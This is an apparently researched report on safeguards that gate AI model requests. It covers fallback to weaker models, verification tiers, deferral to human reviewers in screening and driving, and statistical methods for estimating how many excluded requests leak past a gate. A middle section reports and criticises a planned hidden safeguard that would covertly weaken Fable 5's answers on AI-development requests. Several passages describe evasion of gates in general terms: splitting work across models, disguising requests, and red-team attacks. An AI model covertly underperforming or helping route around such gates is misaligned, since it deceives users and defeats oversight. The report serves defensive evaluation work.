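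Fallback probably adds little risk of its own. Anyone can choose Opus 5 from the menu, so an attacker whose request is redirected there gains almost nothing. If Opus 5 is safe enough to offer to the public, it is probably safe enough to receive Fable 5's flagged requests. The possible exception is an answer that Fable 5 has already begun, because Opus 5 then starts from a stronger model's work.

To check the condition, a developer can turn off the weaker model's safeguards and test it on the steps in the threat model. The test should include a comparison with people who have only a search engine, since the weaker model could do worse than Fable 5 and still be harmful. The developer should also test complete projects in which a person can use both models, because an attacker could get the innocent-looking parts from Fable 5 and the rest from Opus.

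Another check is to test Fable 5 and its fallback model together, as users encounter them. If the gate works, Fable 5 with fallback should do about as well on dangerous tasks as the weaker model alone. Anthropic reported this result for cybersecurity at launch, when Fable 5 performed similarly to Opus 4.8. Outsiders can run such tests too, since the UK AI Security Institute's testing software can run Fable 5 with its fallback model.

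The weaker model needs to be weaker at the dangerous tasks but may be just as good at everything else, so general benchmarks don't establish whether it is weak enough to receive excluded inputs. On the scientific research benchmark above, Opus 5 scored 29.0% and Fable 5 scored 24.7%, a difference within the margin of error.

Anthropic had to make this judgement again when it released Opus 5 in the summer of 2026. *Introducing Claude Opus 5* reports that the model was close to Mythos 5 at finding software vulnerabilities but far behind at exploiting them. Anthropic had avoided training it on cybersecurity tasks, but it improved at them anyway as its general abilities grew. Anthropic kept Opus 4.8 as the fallback for cybersecurity requests, including those that Opus 5's classifiers flag.

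Anthropic did move the biology fallback to Opus 5, where the evidence is less reassuring. Opus 5 scored 7.7 percentage points higher than Opus 4.8 at predicting how changes in a protein affect its function. This task is similar to the virus-shell task Anthropic used to explain its concern about Fable 5. Anthropic argues that the greatest biological risks come from long research projects that a model carries out by itself, where Opus 5 still has important limitations. But if shorter answers are enough to help an expert attacker, changing the fallback model increased the risk.

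Opus 5.5 is even more capable in biology, and Anthropic gave it classifiers similar to Fable 5's. Its flagged biology requests go to Opus 5, and Fable 5 and 5.1 aren't permitted to fall back to Opus 5.5. So biologists stay on Opus 5 while the models available for other work improve. Each new release increases what a wrongly blocked user loses, which under the cost formula is a reason to narrow the safety margin.

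### OpenAI's rerouting

OpenAI has used the same kind of fallback for cybersecurity. After releasing GPT-5.3-Codex, a programming model, in February 2026, the company could reroute risky-looking requests to the less capable GPT-5.2. OpenAI's *Introducing Trusted Access for Cyber* (2026) warned that the safeguards might affect legitimate developers and security professionals while the company calibrated its classifiers.

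In September 2025, OpenAI announced that ChatGPT would send some sensitive conversations, such as those with signs of acute distress, to a reasoning model, whichever model the user had picked. This reroutes them to a more capable model rather than a weaker one. The worry is a careless answer, so a more capable model makes sense, as it did for the hard maths questions in the study by Yang and colleagues. OpenAI has to check whether the receiving model handles distress better than the one it replaces.

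Such conversations are also hard to recognise one message at a time. OpenAI notes that a user's harmful intent may become clear only from the wider conversation, so it has added a safeguard called "safety context", which combines warning signs from several conversations.

### The hidden safeguard of June 2026

According to Fable 5's original system card, published on 9 June 2026, the model would still answer requests about developing frontier language models, but Anthropic would make it less effective on them without telling the user. Anthropic could rewrite the prompt, steer the model's internal activations, or use a lightly retrained version of the model. The blogger thezvi, in *Claude Fable 5 and Mythos 5*, quotes Anthropic's estimate that this would affect about 0.03% of traffic, from fewer than 0.1% of organisations.

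Anthropic said it imposed the restriction because Fable 5 could speed up other developers who were building dangerous systems without comparable safeguards. Its terms already forbade using Claude to develop competing models, but the developers it worried about most were the most likely to ignore them. Quiroz-Gutierrez (2026), in *After backlash, Anthropic says its AI will now tell users*, reports that the restriction was also meant to keep Claude from helping US adversaries optimise their chips.

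The case for hiding the safeguard was that people can probe a visible one, and making it withstand probing takes time and requires a wider margin. Anthropic believed that a hidden safeguard could be narrow, cause very few false blocks and be ready at launch.

Researchers objected within hours. Goldman (2026), in *Anthropic walks back covert capability limits on Claude Fable 5*, collected several of their responses:

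- Nathan Lambert, who works on open models, called it "appalling" to lose access to leading models "in an under the table fashion", and said it made Anthropic look opposed to science.
- Dean Ball, a former White House adviser, wrote that "secret sabotage" lent weight to the claim that AI companies use safety as an excuse for monopoly.
- Jeremy Howard of the research group Fast AI argued that Anthropic would keep using its best model for frontier research while hindering everyone else, so the frontier would still advance and power would become more concentrated.
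- Behnam Neyshabur, who had co-led Anthropic's work on an AI scientist, said the policy would obstruct AI research on diseases such as cancer.

Howard's and Neyshabur's objections apply equally to a restriction that users can see. The objection to secrecy itself is that it damages trust far beyond the requests it affects. If users know that Fable 5 sometimes gives deliberately weakened answers, they can't tell whether a poor answer about machine learning is one of them. thezvi argues that visibly switching models in ten times as many cases would do less harm than leaving so many users suspicious.

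Secrecy would also have made the safeguard harder to correct. Users can't report a false block they can't see, so Anthropic would have lost a main source of evidence for its claim that false blocks were rare. A researcher might have spent days searching their own work for the cause of a problem that the safeguard had created.

The hidden safeguard would have singled out particular requests and given them worse help that looked like the usual kind. In Anthropic's defence, thezvi points out that every AI company's training already suppresses some answers in ways users can't see, but those limits apply to everyone.

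Anthropic reversed the policy on 10 June, the day after the launch, and apologised for making "the wrong tradeoff". It said flagged requests would visibly fall back to Opus 4.8 and API customers would receive a reason for each refusal. It also warned of more false blocks while it improved the classifiers, because a visible safeguard is easier to work around. A tenfold increase, as in thezvi's comparison, would raise the number of affected requests from 300 to 3,000 in a million.

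The restriction itself remained. Willison (2026), in *Anthropic Walks Back Policy That Could Have ‘Sabotaged’ AI Researchers Using Claude*, welcomed the change but thought Anthropic should drop this category of refusals. Anthropic later extended similar classifiers to Opus 5.5.

### Fewer limits for verified users

Fallback to a weaker model treats a hospital's security team and a criminal the same way if they send the same request. Verification programmes are meant to distinguish them by checking who the user is, an approach Wybitul proposed for biology.

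An imperfect check can still change the decision. Suppose that 0.2% of requests for one kind of security work are malicious, and that the gate should block requests when the malicious share is above 0.1%. If 80% of legitimate users pass verification and 5% of malicious ones do, the malicious share among verified users falls to about 0.0125%, and the gate can let their requests through. The 20% of legitimate users who fail verification or never apply remain blocked.

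OpenAI started Trusted Access for Cyber in February 2026 because defenders and attackers can send the same requests. Axios' *OpenAI opens powerful cyber tools to verified users* reported plans to extend the programme to thousands of individuals and hundreds of security teams, while Anthropic was giving only about 40 organisations access to Mythos Preview. Applicants in the highest tier could use GPT-5.4-Cyber, a model with fewer restrictions on sensitive security work.

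The programme is now part of Daybreak, OpenAI's range of cybersecurity products, and has two tiers, Blue and Red. The table shows which tier a user needs for fewer refusals.

| Model | Daybreak Blue | Daybreak Red |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-5.5, GPT-5.6 Sol, GPT-6 Sol, GPT-6 Luna | Fewer refusals | Fewer refusals |
| GPT-6 Astra, GPT-6.1 Sol, GPT-6.1 Terra | Usual safeguards, unless the organisation also has Red | Fewer refusals |
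| GPT-6.2 Astra, GPT-6.2 Sol | Usual safeguards | Fewer refusals |
| GPT-6 Cyber | No access | Fewer refusals, with separate approval |

OpenAI may ask applicants about their organisation, its security skills and the defensive work they plan to do. It also considers identity, risk and how much the applicant could strengthen cybersecurity more widely. Approval takes effect only after an administrator enables access and the user turns it on for a request. Some safeguards remain even in the Red tier.

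Individuals must be at least 18 to join Blue, and they can't apply for Red, although OpenAI has made some exceptions. So an independent researcher usually can't get fewer refusals on GPT-6.2 Astra, however good their record. Companies can't use Daybreak in products for their own customers, because OpenAI would have checked the company but not the people sending the requests.

Anthropic's Cyber Verification Program offers certain Opus and Sonnet models with fewer restrictions for defensive work. In September 2026 the company planned to add its more capable Mythos models. Its Life Sciences Verification Program lets professionals use Mythos 5.1 with safeguards designed for life sciences research and development, while the other safeguards stay on. The US government helped develop the programme and enrol its first participants. At that point only a set of US organisations had access to Mythos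 5.1.

Fouad Matin, a cybersecurity researcher at OpenAI, argued for wider access, saying every team needs to secure its systems. "No one should be in the business of picking winners and losers," he told reporters. But any approval process picks some winners, especially one that weighs an applicant's value to the wider field. Anthropic gave a smaller group access to Mythos Preview, saying the model was too good at finding and exploiting flaws for a wide release. According to Axios, some security experts counter that many of the flaws AI tools find are neither new nor easy to exploit. If so, tight limits on finding them would be harder to justify.

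### Stricter limits for flagged users

A developer can also set stricter limits for particular users. OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra refuses a broader range of dual-use requests from users OpenAI has flagged as potentially high risk, so two people can send the same words and get different responses. Astra also applies stricter limits on subjects such as eating disorders and age-restricted goods to users OpenAI knows or predicts to be under 18. Anthropic is working on using "account trust signals" in the safeguards on its Opus models.

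Applying a stricter threshold only to users the developer has flagged leaves most users unaffected, whereas applying it to everyone would block many more harmless requests. It does burden people whom the developer flags by mistake. Someone who researches malware for a living may look suspicious because of that work, and would then have more work requests refused. A determined attacker may be able to avoid the stricter threshold by opening a new account, unless the developer checks who is behind it.

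## Handing excluded cases to people

A system can pass an input to a person instead of refusing it or sending it to another model. Researchers call this deferral. A bank's assistant might send a difficult question to a member of staff, and a screening program might leave a doubtful scan for a radiologist.

### When a person should take the case

A confidence threshold hands cases to a person based only on how likely the model is to be wrong. But the person may be no more accurate, and their time is valuable. *Deferring Concept Bottleneck Models* (2025) notes that always deferring can be a mistake for both reasons.

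Let m(x) be the probability that the model gets input x wrong and h(x) the probability that the person does. If a wrong answer costs 1 and the person's time costs c, the system should defer when:

h(x) + c < m(x)

Suppose three customers write to the bank, and a staff member's time costs 0.05 per question.

| Question | Model's expected cost | Person's expected cost | Better choice |
|---|---:|---:|---|
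| Will a foreign bank reject this payment? | 0.30 | 0.35 + 0.05 = 0.40 | Model |
| Which papers close a dead relative's account? | 0.12 | 0.02 + 0.05 = 0.07 | Person |
| What does a replacement card cost? | 0.03 | 0.01 + 0.05 = 0.06 | Model |

If the model answers all three questions, the expected loss is 0.45. The deferral rule sends staff only the question about the dead relative's account, which lowers the total to 0.40. A confidence threshold that sent staff only the hardest question would send the one about the foreign payment. That would raise the total to 0.55, which is worse than not deferring at all, because staff can't predict what the foreign bank will do either.

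Learning to defer means training a system to choose between handling a case itself and passing it to an expert. *Mastering Multiple-Expert Routing* (2025) credits the idea to Madras and colleagues. It also describes versions with several experts, in which the cost of deferring depends on both the expert and the case.

Mozannar and Sontag (2020), in *Consistent Estimators for Learning to Defer to an Expert*, add an output layer to an existing model and train it with a loss that covers both the model and the person. The model can then concentrate on cases where the person is less accurate. They expect this to help most when the developer has little data or the model is small. However, the developer needs a record of how people handled the same kind of case, and that record becomes outdated when the staff change.

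Hospitals often can't retrain a commercial diagnostic model. Dvijotham, Winkens and colleagues (2022), in *Enhancing the reliability and accuracy of AI-enabled diagnosis*, built a system called CoDoC that works from the model's confidence score alone:

1. For a set of past cases, the developer collects the model's score, the clinician's decision and the true diagnosis.
2. CoDoC estimates how accurate the model and the clinician are at each score. It smooths the estimates across neighbouring scores, because a data set may contain few cases of disease.
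3. For a new case, it defers if clinicians have the advantage at that score.

The developer also chooses how heavily to weigh missed disease against false alarms. On past mammograms from 25,856 women in England, CoDoC produced 25% fewer false positives than the usual two readers with arbitration, found as many cancers, and cut the clinicians' workload by 66%.

For tuberculosis, CoDoC reduced false positives by 5–15% with three of five commercial X-ray systems. Dvijotham and colleagues showed that no deferral strategy based on the score could have significantly improved the results with the other two. The person and the model may well make different mistakes, but deferral based on the score helps only if the score indicates which of them to trust.

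*CT-based artificial intelligence system complementing deep learning model and radiologist for liver fibrosis staging* (2025) describes a later system for grading liver scarring. In that study, radiologists were better at diagnosing cirrhosis and the model was better at diagnosing early scarring. The combined system needed a radiologist's assessment for only 8–26% of cases.

### The Swedish screening trial

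The strongest field evidence on dividing work between AI and people comes from breast screening. European programmes usually have two radiologists read every mammogram, although most show nothing wrong.

The Mammography Screening with Artificial Intelligence trial (MASAI) randomly assigned 105,934 Swedish women to AI-supported screening or standard double reading (Hernström, Josefsson and colleagues, 2025, *Screening performance and characteristics of breast cancer*). In the AI group, a commercial system gave each mammogram a risk score from 1 to 10. One radiologist read scans that scored 1 to 9, and two read those that scored 10. The radiologists could see the scores and, after reading a higher-risk scan, could turn on marks showing suspicious areas.

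*Interval cancer, sensitivity, and specificity* (Gommers, Hernström and colleagues, 2026) later reported the main outcome, the rate of interval cancers, which doctors diagnose between screenings. Lund University's *AI support in breast cancer screening* gives the number in each group.

| | AI-supported | Standard |
|---|---:|---:|
| Women analysed | 53,043 | 52,872 |
| Readings by radiologists | 61,248 | 109,692 |
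| Cancers found at screening | 338 | 262 |
| False positives | 772 | 765 |
| Interval cancers | 82 | 93 |
| Sensitivity | 80.5% | 73.8% |

Radiologists therefore did 44% fewer readings, and they found 29% more cancers with almost no change in false positives. The interval-cancer rate was 12% lower, with a 95% confidence interval from 35% lower to 18% higher. This met the trial's goal of showing that the rate was not more than 20% higher, but it did not establish that AI support reduces interval cancers.

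Sensitivity here is the share of known cancers that screening found. For the AI group, that is 338 out of 420, with the other 82 being interval cancers. The AI group had 76 more cancers found at screening but only 11 fewer interval cancers. Many of the extra cancers might otherwise have appeared at a later screening, and some might never have caused harm. The trial found no increase in the lowest-grade cancers that had not yet spread into surrounding tissue, which is somewhat reassuring.

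MASAI did not test the deferral rule, because the system gave the most suspicious scans a second reader whether or not people were better than the AI at judging them. A radiologist also read every scan, so the trial supports going from two readers to one but provides little evidence about going from one to none. It also cannot separate the effect of the routing from the effect of the marks on the images.

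### Leaving some scans unread

Leibig, Brehmer and colleagues (2022), in *Combining the strengths of radiologists and AI for breast cancer screening*, went further in a simulation on past German mammograms. They set two thresholds on the AI's score. The AI decided on scans it rated as clearly normal or clearly suspicious, and a radiologist decided on those in between. They called this "decision referral". These are the results from two screening sites that had supplied none of the training data:

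| | Cancers caught | Normal scans correctly cleared |
|---|---:|---:|
| One radiologist | 87.2% | 93.4% |
| AI alone | 84.6% | 91.3% |
| Decision referral | 89.8% | 94.3% |

The AI was worse than the radiologist overall but better on the scans where it was confident, so the two together did better than either alone. The AI cleared 63% of scans without a radiologist. However, the data included only cancers that screening had originally found, so the simulation couldn't measure performance on cancers that both readers had missed. The simulation also assumed that radiologists would accept every confident AI decision.

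*Nationwide real-world implementation of AI for cancer detection in population-based mammography screening* (Eisemann, Bunk and colleagues, 2025) then studied this approach in live screening of 461,818 German women. The AI labelled clearly normal scans and warned radiologists when they cleared a scan it had rated highly suspicious. With AI support, radiologists found an estimated 6.7 cancers per 1,000 women, compared with 5.7 without it, and recalled slightly fewer women.

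This study was not randomised. Radiologists chose for each scan whether to use the AI viewer, and some used it for scans labelled normal and switched to other software for the rest. Eisemann and colleagues had to correct statistically for the resulting difference between the groups, which makes the estimate less reliable than MASAI's.

Radiologists still read the scans labelled normal, so the results show roughly what they would have missed by skipping them. In the AI group, they recalled 1,905 women from about 155,000 such scans and found 20 cancers. Without those readings, the group's estimated detection rate would still have been 16.7% higher than the control group's, and its recall rate 15% lower. A screening programme would have to decide whether finding those 20 cancers justifies the readings and the 1,885 false alarms.

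A Spanish trial of 31,301 women tested a workflow in which the AI alone cleared low-risk scans. *Mammography AI approach finds more breast cancers, reduces workload* (Allegretto, 2026) reports that radiologists' workload fell by 63.6%. Detection rose from 6.3 to 7.3 cancers per 1,000, but recalls also rose, from 48 to 55 per 1,000. According to the summary on cancer.fr, standard double reading ran in parallel, so no woman depended on the AI alone.

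*Artificial Intelligence as a Triage Partner in Breast Cancer Screening* (Yao and Chae, 2026) describes a Norwegian study of past scans in which triage could have cut reading by about 70% while missing 2.7% of the cancers found at screening. CNA's *England launches world's largest AI-aided breast cancer screening trial* (2026) reports that a three-year English programme will involve nearly 700,000 women.

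Chest X-rays are harder to automate this way. *Human–machine partnership with artificial intelligence for chest radiograph diagnosis* (2019) tested a system that assessed X-rays for pneumonia when its confidence was high, which was in over half of cases, and passed the rest to a group of people. The combination was more accurate than either alone, though only in an experiment.

In 2022 the company Oxipit received European certification for software that reports normal chest X-rays without a radiologist. *Autonomous Chest Radiograph Reporting Using AI* (Plesner et al., 2023) tested a commercial system on X-rays from 1,529 patients at Danish hospitals. The system flagged 99.1% of the abnormal X-rays, but it could have cleared only 120 (7.8% of the total) without a radiologist. Deferral saves a lot of work only when easy cases are common, as they are in breast screening, where most women have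 no abnormality. Most of the patients in this study had an abnormal X-ray.

### How people respond to deferred cases

Simulations of deferral usually assume that people judge a deferred case as they would have without the AI. *Role of Human-AI Interaction in Selective Prediction* (Bondi et al., 2022) tested this assumption with wildlife photographs. People became significantly more accurate when they learned that the AI had deferred but did not see its guess.

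Seeing a wrong guess from the model can make a human reviewer much less accurate. In *Automation Bias in Mammography* (2023), Dratsch and colleagues had 27 radiologists rate mammograms alongside suggestions they believed came from an AI. The least experienced radiologists gave the right rating about 80% of the time when the suggestion was right and 20% when it was wrong. For the most experienced, the figures were 82% and 45%. Deferred cases are often those where the model's guess is least reliable, which is a good reason to hide that guess from the reviewer.

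For this reason, Leibig and colleagues designed their system to withhold the AI's opinion on referred scans. In the German field study, a warning appeared only after the radiologist had judged a suspicious scan to be normal. Radiologists accepted 1,077 of the 2,233 warnings they saw, which led to 204 cancer diagnoses.

In MASAI, by contrast, radiologists saw the risk score from the start. The trial's designers hoped this would make them more alert on high-risk scans and less likely to raise false alarms on low-risk ones. The instructions were to recall women whose scans the AI put in its extra-high-risk group unless the finding was an obvious false alarm, but radiologists recalled only 38.9% of them.

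People can also overrule the AI when it is right. *Impact of using artificial intelligence as a second reader in breast screening including arbitration* describes a study of 50,000 women in which 22 human readers settled disagreements between the initial readers, one of which was an AI in one arm of the study. The 22 readers corrected many of the AI's false alarms, but they also dismissed some scans from women who later developed cancer. An AI's ability to detect subtle early signs is of little use if the person making the final decision can't see them.

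Reviewers may also become less alert when most referrals turn up no problem. In *Prospective evaluation of artificial intelligence integration into breast cancer screening in multiple workflow settings*, an AI sent 1,345 scans for an extra human review. Reviewers recalled 55 women and found 11 cancers, about one for every 122 reviews. About 90% of these reviews took no longer than reading a routine scan. This kept the extra work manageable, but the figures can't show whether reviewers would stay alert after years of such referrals.

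The evidence on lost skill comes from AI that assists people on cases instead of taking them over. Budzyń and colleagues (2025) studied doctors at four Polish centres that had introduced AI to highlight growths during colonoscopy. In procedures without the AI, doctors found a precancerous growth in 28.4% of patients before its introduction and 22.4% afterwards. The study was observational. Deferral might have a different effect, since people would keep practising on hard cases, but trainees would see fewer of the ordinary cases from which they learn what normal looks like.

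### When a car asks its driver to take over

A radiologist can look at a deferred scan the next day, but a car has only seconds to hand control to its driver as it approaches the edge of its operational design domain, the conditions in which it may drive itself. The driver may be reading or watching a film, and needs time to understand what is happening on the road before steering safely.

In *Takeover Time in Highly Automated Vehicles* (2017), Eriksson and Stanton asked 26 drivers in a simulator to take back control when there was no emergency. The drivers took between 1.9 and 25.7 seconds, and generally took longer if they had been reading. *Determinants of take-over time from automated driving* (2019), a review of 129 studies by Zhang, de Winter and colleagues, found that people responded faster in urgent situations and more slowly when using a handheld device. A driver can respond fast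 but badly by grabbing the wheel before working out what is happening.

The car therefore needs a fallback in case the driver doesn't respond. UN Regulation 157, which covers automated lane-keeping on motorways, requires the car to issue a request for the driver to take over and, if the driver doesn't, to stop with its hazard lights on. Except in a severe failure, it must normally wait at least ten seconds after the request before starting this manoeuvre. It should brake no harder than 4 metres per second squared unless there is an emergency.

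At 120 km/h, a self-driving car covers about 333 metres in the ten seconds its driver has to respond to a takeover request, and needs another 139 metres to stop if it brakes at 4 m/s². To stop before the boundary of its permitted conditions, it would have to make the request about 470 metres in advance. This is easy for a motorway exit on a map, but often impossible for sudden fog or new roadworks. In those cases, the car must be able to drive safely for a short distance outside its permitted conditions.

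Stopping isn't always safe either. In San Francisco in October 2023, a driverless Cruise taxi struck a pedestrian whom another car had knocked into its path. It stopped, then tried to pull over and dragged the pedestrian about six metres. Pulling over was meant to reduce risk, but it caused further injury because the car's software had assessed the situation incorrectly. Such errors are more likely when a system has just left its permitted conditions.

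### Staff, queues and harder work

Deferral works only if enough people are available to review the deferred cases. The gate in the opening example stopped 20,970 of a million requests, nearly all of them harmless. If each review took three minutes, reviewing them all would take about 1,050 hours, so a service with a million requests a day would need about 150 people, each reviewing for seven hours a day.

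Delays can grow quickly even before the staff are fully occupied. Suppose one employee can handle ten deferred questions an hour on average, and arrivals and handling times vary at random. In a standard queueing model, the average time from arrival to answer is 1/(10 − λ) hours, where λ is the average number of arrivals per hour. This time is 30 minutes with eight arrivals an hour and two hours with 9.5. At ten or more, the backlog grows without limit.

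The cost c in the deferral rule should therefore rise as the queue grows, so that the system defers less when staff are busy. This is reasonable if the concern is an ordinary wrong answer. It would be dangerous for excluded requests about weapons, because an attacker could flood the queue to get more of them answered. When no reviewer is free, the system should refuse those requests or send them to a weaker model.

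The work left for people is also harder. In the German field study, radiologists spent an average of 39 seconds on scans labelled normal and 67 seconds on the others. If 60% of scans were labelled normal and nobody read them, the number of readings would fall by 60% but the time spent would fall by only about 47%, because the average reading would take 67 seconds instead of 50. A manager who cut staff by 60% would leave the remaining radiologists with about a third more work than they had time for.

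The difficulty of deferred cases also affects the rule for when to defer. If bank staff make errors on 5% of all questions, they may well make errors on 15% of the deferred ones, and a system that uses the 5% figure will defer too often. The developer should measure people's accuracy on the deferred cases, and keep measuring it as the staff and the workload change.

A person who reviews a dangerous request, such as the question about viral surface proteins, has no more information about the sender than the gate had. Human review helps if the reviewer can check the sender's credentials or ask about the project. Otherwise, the reviewer can only guess whether the request is legitimate.

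## Measuring how many excluded inputs still get through

Refusals, fallback models and human reviewers handle only the requests that the gate stops. In the opening example, ten of the 979,030 requests that the gate passed were ones it should have stopped.

### What a clean sample rules out

The obvious method is to draw requests at random from the unflagged stream and have a person label them. If the true leakage rate is r, the chance of finding no leaks in n requests is (1 − r)ⁿ. This falls to 5% when n × r is about 3, so a developer who finds no leaks can be 95% confident that r is below about 3/n. Statisticians call this the rule of three. For a sample of 3,000 requests with no leaks, the upper limit is about 0.1%.

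With 3,000 clean labels, the upper limit on the leak rate is 0.1%, which still allows 979 leaks. The gate caught 990 excluded requests, so its recall could be as low as 990 out of 1,969, or about 50%. The sample is too small to distinguish a gate with 50% recall from the one in the example, which catches 99%.

Finding no excluded requests in a sample of 3,000 is just enough to show that the gate blocks some of them. Without the gate, excluded requests would make up 0.1% of the stream, so a sample of that size would contain three on average, and none about 5% of the time.

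To show that there are at most ten leaks, the developer would need about 294,000 clean labels. At a minute each, that is 4,900 hours of work for a batch of a million requests. The attempt would also probably fail, because a sample that large would contain about three leaks on average if the batch held ten. The sample is likely to be clean only when the true number is well below ten.

Lawyers who search large collections of documents have the same difficulty. *Vetting and Validation of AI-Enabled Tools for Electronic Discovery* (Grossman and Cormack, 2020) illustrates it with a survey that asks 2,400 Canadians whether they were diagnosed with cancer that day. About 617 of Canada's 38 million people are diagnosed each day, so the survey would almost certainly find none of them. It would show only that the number diagnosed that day was below 57,000.

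### Mistakes by the reviewer

This arithmetic assumes perfect labels. A reviewer who wrongly marks one in 1,000 harmless requests as a leak would report about three leaks in the sample of 3,000, which probably contains none. Scaling that up to the whole stream gives an estimate of 979 leaks, almost a hundred times the true number. In the sample of 294,000, the reviewer would report about 294 false leaks and three real ones.

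A second person can quickly recheck the apparent leaks because there are few of them. This should remove careless errors but can't settle disagreements about where the boundary lies. In legal work, according to Grossman and Cormack, two equally qualified reviewers label the same documents differently about 30% of the time.

Reviewers also overlook leaks. If a reviewer recognises only 70% of them and finds none in a sample of 3,000 requests, there could still be up to about 1,400 leaks, compared with 979 if the reviewer recognised every leak. Rechecking doesn't catch these misses, because nobody rechecks requests labelled harmless. The developer can measure the miss rate by adding known excluded requests to the reviewer's sample and counting how many the reviewer misses.

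### Sampling more heavily near the threshold

Most of the 3,000 requests labeled in a random sample are about ordinary topics such as recipes and spreadsheets. The developer can instead label more of the requests that scored just below the gate's threshold, then correct for the uneven sampling.

Suppose 8,000 requests score just below the threshold, and eight of the ten leaks are among them. The developer labels 2,000 of these requests and 1,000 of the others.

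| Part of the stream | Requests | Labelled | Requests that each label represents | Leaks found | Estimated leaks |
|---|---:|---:|---:|---:|---:|
| Just below the threshold | 8,000 | 2,000 | 4 | 2 | 8 |
| Everything else | 971,030 | 1,000 | 971 | 0 | 0 |
| Total | 979,030 | 3,000 | | 2 | 8 |

The correction, called reweighting, counts each leak once for every request it represents. Without it, a developer who found two leaks in 3,000 labeled requests would estimate about 650 in the stream. The uneven sample has a 90% chance of including at least one of the eight leaks near the threshold, while a random sample has about a 3% chance of including any leak.

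The drawback is a weaker limit on leaks among the other 971,030 requests. If the developer labels only 1,000 of them and finds no leaks, the rule of three gives an upper limit of about 2,900, three times as high as before. If the sample happened to include one of the two leaks among these requests, the estimate would jump from 8 to 979.

Reweighting gives the right answer on average whatever the leaked inputs scored, but a single estimate is useful only if most of them scored close to the threshold. This is plausible for people who make no effort to hide what they want. But a good disguise lowers the score, so the most skilled attackers' requests would be in the part of the stream that the developer hardly sampled. Oversampling on other grounds too, such as earlier blocks on the same account, therefore makes sense.

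### A second detector

Another approach is to run a different detector over the same traffic and look for excluded inputs that the gate missed. This detector can be slow, because nobody is waiting for its result, and it can analyse a whole conversation after it has ended. Anthropic says some of Fable 5's safeguards analyse patterns of misuse retroactively, and checks of that kind could help find missed inputs.

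Suppose the second detector catches 800 excluded requests, once people have checked its flags, and the gate had stopped 792 of them. The gate therefore caught 99% of what the other detector found. If that share holds for all excluded requests, the total is:

990 × 800 / 792 = 1,000

Ecologists use the same method to estimate the number of fish in a lake. They mark the fish in one catch and count the marked fish in the next. The developer has also found eight of the ten leaks and can study them.

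Checking the flags is much less work than labelling 294,000 requests, but it is still a lot. A second detector with a false-block rate of 2% would wrongly flag about 19,600 requests in the unflagged stream. A reviewer who misjudged one in 1,000 of those would add about 20 false leaks to the eight real ones.

The calculation assumes that the two detectors miss requests independently. Suppose there are 500 more excluded requests in a language that neither detector handles. The estimate would still be 1,000 excluded requests and 99% recall, but the gate's true recall would be 990 out of 1,500, or 66%. Two classifiers trained on the same examples are likely to share such gaps, so the second detector should use different training data or a different kind of signal.

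### Planted test inputs

Because excluded requests are rare, the developer can test the system by sending some of its own. If it plants 1,000 in live traffic and the gate stops 990, recall on requests like those is probably between 98.2% and 99.5%. By the rule of three, 300 planted requests with no leaks support a recall above 99%. Airports test baggage screeners in a similar way, by adding images of weapons to X-rays of real bags.

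Recall on test sets, covered earlier with the classifiers, is calculated the same way. But planting tests the system that customers use, so it can reveal that an update has broken the gate in one app or that a server has stopped calling the classifier. The developer has to withhold the model's answers to planted requests and leave these requests out of its traffic figures.

The main assumption is that planted requests resemble real ones. In OpenAI's tests of ChatGPT agent, the model by itself responded safely to 96.9% of a filtered set of high-risk and borderline biology requests that resembled real traffic, but to 87.9% of difficult prompts written by experienced attackers with relevant doctorates. Unsafe responses were almost four times as common on the harder set. Nobody knows which set is closer to what a serious attacker would send.

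### How lawyers test what they discarded

In a lawsuit, each side may have to hand over every relevant document from a collection of millions. Search terms or a trained classifier pick out the likely ones, and the lawyers discard most of the others unread. An elusion test checks a random sample of the discarded documents to estimate how many relevant ones the search missed. Courts sometimes order this test, as in *O2COOL v. Deal Genius* (2023, available on FindLaw), where one party had to sample the documents that its search queries had missed.

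Such tests have long been needed. Grossman and Cormack describe a 1985 study in which lawyers and paralegals searched documents about a train accident until they believed they had found at least 75% of the relevant ones, but on average they had found only 20%. The results looked good to the people reading them because 79% of the retrieved documents were relevant.

Elusion is the share of discarded documents that are relevant, and it can be low even when a review misses every relevant document. Grossman and Cormack imagine a collection in which 1% of documents are relevant and a review that selects none of them. The review's elusion is only 1%, but its recall is zero. Overall accuracy is misleading in the same way.

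To turn elusion into recall, the developer also has to know how many excluded requests the gate caught, and it is easy to get this number wrong. ACEDS's *The Elusion Illusion and the AI Revolution*, published by an association of e-discovery specialists, works through a collection of five million documents:

- Reviewers marked 250,000 documents as relevant. A sample suggests that 225,000 of them really are.
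- They marked 750,000 as irrelevant, but a sample suggests that 300,000 of those are relevant.
- Nobody read the other four million. A sample suggests that 80,000 are relevant.

Sampling only the unread pile and trusting the reviewers gives a recall of 250,000 out of 330,000, or 76%. Using all three samples gives 225,000 out of 605,000, or 37%.

A developer could make the same mistake with a gate. Suppose the opening example really had 979 leaks. If the developer assumed that all 20,970 stopped requests belonged to the excluded class, recall would appear to be 95.5%, when it was really about 50%. Every false block would count as a success, so blocking more harmless requests would raise the apparent recall.

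Sampling only the discarded pile can greatly overstate the recall of the whole process. ACEDS reports a June 2026 study by the law firm Redgrave in which a document-review tool had 100% recall, according to a sample of the documents it discarded. An expert then labelled a random sample of the whole collection, without knowing how the tool had sorted it, and put the recall of the whole process at 64%. Human reviewers had wrongly rejected the missing documents. Courts in two large American cases, one against Uber and one over insulin prices, have refused to accept samples of the discarded pile alone.

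Grossman and Cormack recommend sampling every pile, shuffling the samples together, and giving them to a reviewer who doesn't know where each document came from. They suggest sampling 400 of the documents selected to go to the other side, 400 of those that reviewers rejected and 1,600 of those that the software discarded. If the developer sampled 400 of the requests that the gate stopped, about 19 would belong to the excluded class. The developer would then estimate that the gate had caught about 1,000 such requests, with a plausible range of roughly 600 to 1,500.

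This makes the count of caught requests accurate but leaves the original difficulty in the unflagged stream. Grossman and Cormack calculate that finding no relevant documents in a sample of 1,600 discarded ones puts an upper limit of 0.23% on the rate, which would allow about 2,250 leaks in the opening example. Lawyers can often accept that margin because relevant documents are far more common than requests for help with weapons. In the ACEDS example, relevant documents make up 12% of the collection.

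When relevant documents are very rare, Grossman and Cormack advise searching the discarded documents for particular kinds that the review might have missed. This can work well if someone can guess what those documents look like. It doesn't produce a rate of missed documents, because the searcher looks where they are likely to be.

### What attacks on a gate can show

In adversarial testing, the developer asks people to get excluded requests past the gate, sometimes through a bug bounty that pays for each success. A success proves that a leak exists, and the time it took gives some idea of how hard the leak would be for someone else to find.

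Before releasing Fable 5, Anthropic had several groups attack its cybersecurity safeguards. Some of them worked on Opus 4.8 with very similar safeguards.

| Testers | Effort | Result |
|---|---|---|
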